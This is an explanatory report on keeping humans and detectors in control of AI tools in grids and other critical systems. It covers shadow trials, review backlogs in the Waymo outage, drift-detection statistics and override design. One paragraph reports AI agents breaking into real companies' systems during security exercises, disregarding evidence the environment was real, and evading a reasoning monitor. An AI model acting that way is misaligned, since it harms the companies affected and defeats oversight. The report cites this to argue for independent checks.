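Before relying on an AI tool, a company can run it on live data without letting it affect operations. Operators work as usual while the software records what it would have recommended. The trial shows whether the data connections work, how often the tool produces infeasible plans and how much review its recommendations would require. A tool that makes ten recommendations a day produces 900 in 90 days. If all 900 are right, the tool's error rate is probably below about 0.33%, but this estimate applies only to the conditions of that season.

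A trial run can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the advice. If the tool forecasts a line loading of 107% and the operators relieve the line in their own way, nobody learns whether the overload was coming or whether opening the coupler would have worked. Engineers have to replay those cases in a simulator. The trial also doesn't show how operators behave once the recommendations are on their screens, so a trial without errors is no evidence that the review works.

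Measuring operators' vigilance requires showing them deliberately wrong recommendations. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. In a control room, the planted recommendation has to resemble the tool's real errors, such as a plan that relies on a line now under maintenance. The software must block it from reaching any equipment and tell the operator that it was a test immediately after the decision. Tests of actions with severe consequences are safer in a training simulator, because a bug in the blocking software could cause a real accident.

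Planting one error per shift indefinitely puts operators on their guard less than running an exercise with many errors at once, because the planted errors become part of normal work. Estimating an operator's catch rate reasonably precisely requires about 92 planted errors, which would take about six months at 15 shifts a month. Pooling results across the control room gives an estimate much sooner, but can hide the fact that one operator has stopped checking.

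Permanently planting errors also changes the behavior it measures, probably for the better. An operator who would otherwise see one real error in 25 shifts sees 26 errors, and so has more reason to keep looking. However, planting wastes some review time and may lead operators to refuse more good advice. Managers would have to stop planting errors during emergencies, so the catch rate in the most dangerous hours would remain unknown.

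### When requests arrive faster than answers

Even a careful review can fail when too many recommendations arrive at once. Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per recommendation clear 20 a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 recommendations are waiting, and a new one takes 10 minutes to get an answer. Fifteen reviewers would have kept up. If arrivals then fall to 15 a minute, the original ten reviewers need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

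The effect of the delay depends on how soon each request needs an answer. If the limit is five minutes and the reviewers take requests in order of arrival, the wait reaches that limit after ten minutes of the surge. From then on, every answer comes too late, even though all ten people are working at full capacity. If the software removes expired requests from the queue, the same people can still answer 20 of every 30 in time. Grouping requests can help even more. If 15 of the 30 requests arriving each minute have the same cause and one decision covers them all, the reviewers have only 16 decisions a minute to make, and no backlog forms.

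Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average. An operator who needs six minutes per check can do ten an hour. If recommendations arrive at random at an average of five an hour, the average wait before a check begins is three minutes. At nine an hour, which keeps the operator busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 27 minutes, nearly half the time budget in the coupler example.

### Waymo and the San Francisco outage

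A backlog of this kind formed at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Driving a taxi differs from running a grid, but this is also a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

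Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that some signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 17:00, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with someone retrieving it.

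Waymo points out that those 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion and other drivers, not only failures at dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate. A backlog calculation needs the number of confirmation requests and the response times, and the filing gives neither.

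The staffing figures suggest that such a system is easy to overload. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Seven hundred cars would reach that rate if each sent one request every five minutes. On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulties at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of them at once.

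Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Firefighters who can't get through may have to move a car themselves, and Waymo knows of two cases that day in which first responders did so.

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). She said that California often loses power and that "This is not an edge case." Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's own timeline supports Koopman's reading, since the cars could mostly handle dark signals and the trouble came when the company couldn't answer their requests.

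Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without a human standing by. In control room terms, Waymo had made "do nothing" the default while a car waited for an answer, and a stationary car is a poor safe state in the middle of an intersection. Smith also speculates that bad sorting and queuing of requests could have made the delays spiral. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so late answers may have caused new stops. If so, such a backlog grows faster than the simple calculation above suggests.

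Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the regulator that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. Each car has a human driver supervising its driver-assistance software, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of cars. This avoids the queue but requires paying a driver for every car.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Marking a region replaces many small approvals with one large decision, as grouping requests by cause does. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The change is sensible if the cars were nearly always right about dark signals. The filing doesn't include how often remote workers told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the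 confirmations gave.

California's regulators have tightened some rules, but the documents described here contain no finding on what caused the stops. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees the safety of driverless cars, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The regulations set standards for remote operations staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that they also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. A separate state law required companies, by 1 July 2026, to connect first responders to a person by phone within 30 seconds, but it does not limit the time until the car moves.

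The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the taxi service, asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions and approved an expansion of the service in August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage. CPUC staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed CPUC decision from September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports and has no section on the outage. The explanation of what went wrong therefore still depends mostly on Waymo's own account.

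The changes had a difficult test on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks and Waymo cars were again caught in gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for tougher standards and for proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large incidents. This time the complaint went beyond slow answers, as Lurie's letter cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed".

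## When real conditions depart from the model's predictions

An operator who reviews the coupler recommendation checks only one action, but the error behind a bad recommendation usually outlasts it. If the tool's network model still includes the line that went out of service at noon, all its advice for that part of the grid is suspect until someone corrects the model, which could be at 17:20 or the next morning. Control rooms therefore also need a way to notice when the real system no longer matches the model.

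The tool's confidence figure can stay high when real conditions depart from the model's predictions, because the model usually calculates that figure from the current inputs and from how well similar inputs predicted outcomes in the past.

### Five kinds of departure

The measurements can be faulty or stale. Suppose the meter on the line freezes at 88% at 16:40. The operator and the tool both receive this plausible number, and the tool's confidence stays high because 88% is a common value. The main clue is that the reading doesn't change at all, whereas real loads vary slightly from minute to minute. A meter that reads five points low but still responds to changes in load is harder to catch, because the error shows up only in comparison with other meters. For example, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses.

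Alternatively, the readings may be right but the network may have changed. When the crew takes the neighbouring line out at noon, the flows on several nearby lines depart from the tool's predictions at the same time. An operator who compares these differences can often work out which line is missing. The tool's confidence figure is still based on years of data in which that line was in service.

*Distribution shift* occurs when conditions change from those in the forecasting model's training data. It can happen even when the meters and the network model are correct. If the hottest day in the training data reached 37°C and today reaches 42°C, the forecasting model extrapolates beyond its examples, and an ordinary neural network does not indicate when it is doing so. The operator sees forecasts that err in the same direction hour after hour.

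A missing variable is harder to find because the inputs can all look normal. Suppose a new tariff leads thousands of people to start charging their cars at 23:00. A forecasting model that uses only the temperature, the date and past demand has no input for the tariff. Its confidence was justified while tariffs stayed the same. The operator sees unexplained errors at 23:00 and may learn the cause from a colleague or a newspaper.

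Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the tool forecasts that a line will reach 107% loading, the operator opens the coupler in response, and the line peaks at 92%. In the records, the forecast now looks 15 points too high. If engineers retrain the model on these records without including the switching, it will learn that such conditions don't lead to overloads. It may then stop warning of them and give a high confidence figure, because each overload that operators prevented was recorded as a case where the conditions were safe.

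Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*, in a paper of that name. It can also make forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose a published forecast of 1,000 MW at 18:00 leads factories to cut their demand by 80 MW, so the actual peak is 920 MW. If the model simply learns from the latest outcome, it forecasts 920 MW for the next day, the factories don't respond, and demand reaches 1,000 MW, so the forecast is wrong on both days. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording every response and having the model predict demand both with and without the response.

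### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of August 2003, in which a relay wrongly disconnected the Sammis–Star line, involved several of these departures in one afternoon. The *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. The control rooms used conventional software rather than AI, but their experience still applies to AI tools, which depend on the same kinds of measurements, alarms and network models.

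The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what happened at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stalled. The main server failed at 14:41 and automatically passed its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms still weren't working.

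FirstEnergy's system was still collecting mostly correct readings and sending them to neighbouring utilities, so an operator who had opened the right screen could have seen the trouble. But operators rely on alarms to know which screen to open, and when no alarms came, they assumed that nothing had changed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to report that a shared line had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it didn't match the information from his own tools. Other callers, including a nuclear plant, also offered clues that the operators didn't connect.

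MISO, the regional coordinator that should have warned FirstEnergy, had an outdated network model. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and fed a program that checked whether the grid could survive the loss of another component. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. But he had switched off the automatic runs to find the fault, and he went to lunch without switching them back on.

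Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had disconnected and the model still included it, so the estimator failed again. An engineer suspected that line at 15:09, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. Another 20 minutes passed before they phoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. The estimator and the security check were fully back at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

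The estimator's failure at least showed MISO that something was wrong. A wrong line status can leave an estimator with no solution that fits the measurements, but a neural network that goes straight from measurements to a recommendation will still produce one. A control room that installs such a network would benefit from keeping the estimator running and showing its mismatch beside the recommendation.

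The models used to run the grid before the blackout also left out the height of the trees. The Task Force's simulations show that at 15:05, just before the first of FirstEnergy's three main line failures, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Harding–Chamberlin then hit a tree while carrying 44% of its rated load. Hanna–Juniper failed at 88% and Star–South Canton at 93% of its emergency rating. All three were within their limits, but those limits were valid only if FirstEnergy had kept the space under the lines clear. An AI recommendation at 15:10 to move power onto Hanna–Juniper would have passed every check against the limits database.

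### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020*, electricity demand fell by 20% or more during full lockdowns in several countries, and for weeks the daily pattern of demand resembled a Sunday's.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) examines how the lockdown affected French load forecasts. The forecasting models used the weather and the calendar, and were trained on years when offices and factories were open on a working Tuesday. In late March 2020, the inputs still described a working Tuesday with ordinary weather. The models had no input for the lockdown, so their forecasts were poor. The problem was a missing variable as much as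 a distribution shift. Few people would call these statistical models AI, but a neural network with the same inputs would have had the same problem.

The fall in demand during the lockdown was easy to detect. Every operator knew about the lockdown, and if a forecast is normally off by about 1.5%, a 15% fall is ten times the usual error. Deciding what to forecast instead was harder. Obst and colleagues used a method called a Kalman filter to adjust the model after each new observation, which greatly reduced the errors without giving the model any information about the lockdown.

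Self-adjustment works because the lockdown lasted long enough for the model to learn from it. It can't help on the first day, and its forecasts are wrong again for a while when the offices reopen. A less obvious danger in a control room is that the model will adjust just as smoothly to a broken meter. Its errors then shrink and the forecast looks accurate, even though it is predicting the faulty readings.

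### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, does not list AI among the causes. The day had begun normally, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that solar and wind output were within their usual range for the season.

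Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines supply it and raise the voltage. Shortly after noon, there were two episodes of oscillation, in which parts of the grid swing against each other. Operators in Spain and France responded by reducing exports and reconnecting some lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which was still within its limits at 12:32.

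Over the next minute, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW. They absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, however high the voltage was, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Generators then began to disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage, and each disconnection reduced absorption further. Power Magazine reports that Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

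Part of the problem was a wrong assumption about the system. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, said that its planning always assumed generators met the technical rules, but that some had not absorbed the required reactive power. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this explanation, but the expert panel also found that some conventional generators diverged from the requirements. The panel also found that Red Eléctrica had to switch its own voltage-control equipment by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of its *shunt reactors*, which absorb reactive power, was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

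Grid operators could barely monitor small rooftop solar systems, yet data from two manufacturers of the systems' electronics show that many switched off as the voltage rose. A model of the grid that left them out would have underestimated how quickly generation was being lost.

The automatic defences worked as designed, disconnecting customers when the grid's frequency fell, but the original problem was high voltage. Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of *inertia*, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects that explanation. A detector that monitored only frequency or inertia would therefore not have measured the rise in voltage.

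A more useful quantity was the gap between the reactive power that generators should have been absorbing and what they actually absorbed, but pv magazine reports that operators had no real-time display of it. Monitoring it might have revealed the weakness hours or weeks before the blackout, when there was still time to act, whereas nobody could have properly reviewed a recommendation in the last 78 seconds.

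It would be hard to prove that an AI tool could have predicted the collapse. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel admitting that some plant owners had no recordings showing why their generators disconnected, and that some clocks were too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. A developer who trained or tested a model on this blackout would have to guess at part of what happened.

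### Adding up small errors

Detection starts with the difference between a prediction and the later measurement. Let *z*<sub>t</sub> be the measurement at step *t* minus its prediction, divided by the standard deviation of such differences in normal operation. If errors in forecasts of a line's loading normally have a standard deviation of two percentage points, a measurement three points above the forecast gives *z*<sub>t</sub> = 1.5.

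A simple alarm goes off when one error exceeds three standard deviations. It would catch a lockdown, but it ignores a long run of moderate errors because each one, taken alone, could be chance. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the errors up:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z*<sub>t</sub> − *k*), with an alarm when *S*<sub>t</sub> exceeds *h*.

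The sum starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance *k* at every step keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative during a quiet morning, which would hide a problem in the afternoon. The threshold *h* sets how large the sum must get to trigger the alarm.

If *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4 and the error stays at 1.5 standard deviations, each step adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. The sum reaches the threshold at step 4 and exceeds it at step 5, which triggers the alarm. With a reading every five minutes, that takes 25 minutes.

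A constant error of 1.5 would never trigger the three-sigma alarm, but real errors are noisy. If they vary normally around 1.5, each has about a 6.7% chance of exceeding 3, so the alarm takes about 15 steps, or 75 minutes, to trigger on average. That is longer than the total time available in the coupler example. With the same noise, the cumulative sum still takes about five steps on average. The table shows one invented run.

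| Step | Error *z* | Sum *S* | Alarm from the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | No |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | No |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.8 | Yes |

This version catches only measurements that are too high. A second sum, using −*z* in place of *z*, catches those that are too low. Engineers usually set *k* to half the size of the error they most want to catch, so they have to decide in advance how small a departure matters.

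The test works only if the prediction and the measurement are independent. If a meter freezes at 88% and the forecasting tool relies mainly on that meter, the two will agree closely and the sum will stay near zero. The control room needs a separate check for readings that haven't changed in, say, ten updates. A model that keeps retraining itself can hide a fault in the same way, so it makes sense to also run the test on an older copy that is no longer retrained.

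CISA recommends a related method, statistical process control, which it illustrates with looking for outliers in the equipment downtime that an AI system predicts. This can catch bizarre outputs before the outcome is known. It won't catch a plausible but wrong prediction, like the 92% in the coupler example. CISA's advice to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors is more useful for that. CISA includes the human senses among these sensors, and a technician at the substation might well hear or smell a failing transformer before any model detects it.

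AI agents, which gather information and act over many steps, can explain away evidence that conditions have departed from the model's predictions. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models which had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises tended to disregard or misread evidence that the environment was real. It also found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was a simulation. A control room that uses an agent should therefore run its tests on the measurements themselves, not on the agent's description of them.

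### Prediction intervals and their guarantee

The cumulative sum detects errors after they happen, whereas a *prediction interval* shows beforehand how large an error to expect by giving a range for the actual value, such as a loading of 101% to 113% at 18:00. *Conformal prediction* can calculate such intervals for any forecasting model, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

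Suppose engineers want an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time. They collect 99 past forecasts not used to train the model and sort the errors by absolute size. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is six percentage points, a forecast of 107% gets an interval of 101% to 113%. For *n* past forecasts and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

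If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, the new forecast's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This argument holds even if the model is bad, but the intervals will then be wide.

The guarantee depends on that condition, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. A shift breaks exchangeability because the new errors come from a different source than the old ones, so the new error is more likely to rank near the top. If normally distributed errors double in size, an interval built for 90% contains the truth only about 59% of the time. If they keep the same spread but gain a steady bias of 1.5 standard deviations,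 the figure is about 56%, and in both cases the screen would still show "90%".

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all hours. If storms make up 2% of hours, the intervals could contain the true value in 91% of ordinary hours but only 40% of storm hours and still average 90%. Grid data also routinely break the condition, because a forecast that is too low at 17:00 will probably still be too low at 17:05.

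Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method changes the permitted miss rate after every outcome:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − *miss*<sub>t</sub>),

where α is the target rate, *miss*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and every success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

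This works for any sequence of outcomes, without assuming exchangeability, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the actual miss rate after *T* steps can differ from the target by up to 0.91/(0.01 × *T*), which is about nine percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000. At one step every five minutes, 10,000 steps take about five weeks. The method could miss repeatedly during a two-hour storm and offset those misses with wide intervals over the following quiet days.

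*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) presents a method based on the controllers that regulate industrial equipment. The method reacts to the running total of misses and can predict regular patterns in the errors, such as a forecast that is always worse at dusk. The paper tests it on electricity demand, among other data. Learning such patterns helps with changes that recur, but a first-of-its-kind event like the Iberian blackout offers no pattern to learn.

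All these methods also depend on knowing the outcome, so a six-hour forecast made at noon gives no feedback until 18:00. In a control room, the width of an adaptive interval may be its most useful feature. If the interval for a line grows from 12 points to 30 over an afternoon, the operator can see that recent forecasts have been poor and that the latest one deserves little weight.

### The cost of false alarms

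A detector sensitive enough to catch small departures will also go off by chance. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the upward cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once every 340 steps, or every 28 hours with five-minute readings. A control room might monitor 200 lines, which together would give about seven false alarms an hour. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold *h*, assuming normally distributed errors that are independent from one step to the next.

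| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms on one line | False alarms a day on 200 lines | Time to catch an error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 4 | 28 hours | about 170 | 25 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 5 | 3 days | about 60 | 30 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 8 | 66 days | 3 | 45 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 10 | 16 months | 0.4 | 55 minutes |
| One error above 3 | 2.6 days | about 80 | 75 minutes on average |

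The detection times for the cumulative sum apply to a steady error. With *h* = 5, the sum gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma alarm and detects the error faster. Raising *h* from 5 to 8 delays detection by another 15 minutes but removes about 95% of the false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for a slow problem such as a drifting meter, but not for a line that might overload within the hour.

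Real forecast errors persist from one step to the next, for instance while a bank of cloud passes over a region's solar panels. This makes false alarms more frequent, possibly much more frequent, than in the table. Engineers should therefore choose *h* by replaying several months of the grid's own data and counting the alarms.

Three false alarms a day may still be too many if real departures are rare. If a real one occurs once a month across the 200 lines and the detector catches every one, operators would get about 90 false alarms for each real one with *h* = 8. They would then have good reason to assume that the next alarm is false. CISA advises owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. It warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns.

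Checking whether neighbouring lines deviate together can also reduce the number of alarms. A line missing from the network model disturbs the predictions for several neighbours at once, while random noise mostly affects lines one at a time. Software could alert the operator when three lines around the same substation show moderate sums, and send an isolated alarm to an engineer to look at the next day. Combining related alarms into one message also helps when one event sets off hundreds of them, as happened with Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut. The message should list the predictions that no longer fit, because the operator has to decide whether to stop using the whole tool or only part of it.

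The detector can also fail silently. FirstEnergy's alarm system could not signal its own failure. A simple precaution is to feed the detector an artificial error every hour on a test channel, and have a separate computer alert the control room if no alarm follows.

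## Manual override and automatic fallback

When a detector shows that the model no longer fits the real system, control still has to pass from the AI to something else. An operator can override the AI, or software can switch to a fallback automatically. Either method can fail even if the decision to use it was right.

### Five ways to intervene

Suppose an AI tool manages the flow into a storage tank at a chemical plant. It recommends large changes to an operator and makes small ones itself. An operator who distrusts the tool has five options, and each leaves different work to do afterwards.

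| Override | What happens at the tank | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one recommendation | The inflow stays as it was | The tool keeps working from the same data, so its next recommendation may be wrong too |
| Change the recommendation | The inflow rises by half the proposed amount | Someone has to check the new value |
| Suspend the tool | The AI no longer sets the inflow | Something else has to set it |
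| Stop the process | The inlet valve closes | The liquid upstream needs somewhere to go |
| Take direct control | The operator sets the valve | The operator has to keep watching and adjusting it |

A button marked "AI off" could do any of the last three. Suppose the operator presses it when the inlet valve is 60% open. If the button only suspends the tool, the valve may stay open and keep filling the tank while the operator believes the process has stopped. A better label would state what happens to the valve.

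### What an override needs

Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. For physical equipment, that control has at least five requirements:

- *Authority.* The operator may act at once, without asking a manager and without a penalty for lost production if the alarm proves false.
- *A control within reach.* The operator can get to it and use it in the time available.
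- *A separate path.* The command doesn't pass through the component that has failed. A stop button on the AI's own screen is useless if that screen has frozen.
- *A clear display of who is in control.* The operator can see whether the AI, a simpler controller or a person is setting the valve.
- *No silent return to automatic.* Once a person has taken over, the automation stays out until someone deliberately hands control back.

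Three well-documented accidents, including two crashes of the same aircraft model, show what happens when some of these conditions aren't met and why meeting them all isn't enough. None involved AI, but an AI controller would need the same kinds of switches, displays and rules.

### The cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a conventional program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it appeared too high relative to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger MCAS.

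*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes two ways to override MCAS. Switches on the pilots' control wheels moved the stabiliser back electrically, but MCAS moved it again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. Two cut-out switches stopped MCAS permanently but also disconnected the pilots' electric switches, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a separate wheel by hand.

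The cut-out switches could stop MCAS. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS several times before the captain noticed the pattern and used the switches. When he restored power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he used the switches again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 MCAS inputs in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

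On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of fault and apparently did use the cut-out. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The Independent reported that the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct the stabiliser by hand. They then restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

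The pilots had the authority to override MCAS and the switches were within reach. But MCAS and the pilots' electric controls shared a connection to the motor, so cutting off MCAS also cut off the electric controls. The display was poor too. The crews got warnings of a stall and of disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but none of the alerts that the NTSB lists identified the automatic system that was moving the stabiliser. MCAS also failed the last requirement, because it resumed five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

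Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings the fault would set off. A company testing an override for an AI controller could easily repeat this mistake by announcing "the AI has failed" and timing how fast operators press the button. A better test would feed the controller a bad reading and expose the operators to all the alarms that follow.

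Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions contributed to the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian authorities blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable", and US and French investigators harshly criticised their report. The first Lion Air crew's success shows that recovery was possible in some conditions. But an override is a weak safeguard if the crew must use it early, before the aircraft is badly out of trim and flying fast, while the fault itself is distracting them.

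### Overriding the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

The 737 MAX crashes suggest that people should always be able to overrule automation, but the Three Mile Island accident suggests otherwise, because operators there overrode a correct automatic response.

The reactor was losing water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes, the operators had shut down one pump and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The plant lost an average of about 320 gallons a minute over the first 100 minutes, which the pumps could have replaced at full flow but not at the reduced flow. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged.

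The operators acted as they did because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. But the pressure was falling, which pointed to a leak, and the rising level misled them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first responded with a near-total ban on such overrides. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident began, directed plants to make sure that "operators do not override automatic actions of engineered safety features". Sixteen days later, *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases where letting the safety feature run would be unsafe. For example, NRC wrote that operators should stop emergency injection if it threatens the reactor vessel.

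Neither always deferring to the operator nor always deferring to the automation would have prevented both kinds of accident. In each case, the harmful action followed a misleading reading that another instrument contradicted. On the 737 MAX, the sensor on the other side showed a much lower angle. At Three Mile Island, the pressure didn't fit the operators' interpretation of the water level. A better rule for overriding a safety function would therefore depend on the evidence. At the tank, for instance, an operator might be allowed to start the fallback at any time. They could cancel it only if a second, independent gauge showed a safe level or if closing the inlet would endanger equipment upstream. These exceptions need to be written down in advance, because people won't negotiate them well during an emergency.

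### Where stopping is safe

A stop button is a good override for a train. Once the train has stopped, its brakes hold it in place and the signals keep other trains away, so nobody has to do anything more for a while. Exceptions, such as a train that stops in a burning tunnel, are rare enough that engineers can treat stopping as the normal fallback.

An aircraft in flight can't stop because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the fallback can fly it in a safe circle. The circle gives the crew or the software time to find a better plan, but only until the fuel runs low.

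A power grid has no equivalent of either, since switching it off causes a blackout. Operators can stop the AI, an ability EU law will require for some systems, but the fallback still has to keep the grid running. Leaving everything as it is may not be safe either. In the 107% example, keeping the coupler closed and doing nothing else leads to an overload at 18:00. A usable fallback would be another remedy already tested in the simulator, such as an agreed shift in generation.

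Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which software keeps searching for a safe way out of the current state and checks each plan before adopting it. If the search fails, the system follows the last plan that passed, which leads to a state where it can remain. On a grid, the plan would need an expiry time, because a remedy that worked at 17:00 may not work after another line has failed. Such a plan also wouldn't equip a control room to run for days without the AI.

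### A simple controller that guards a complex one

People are often too slow to start a fallback. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which gives this task to software. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simple one while recovery is still possible. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

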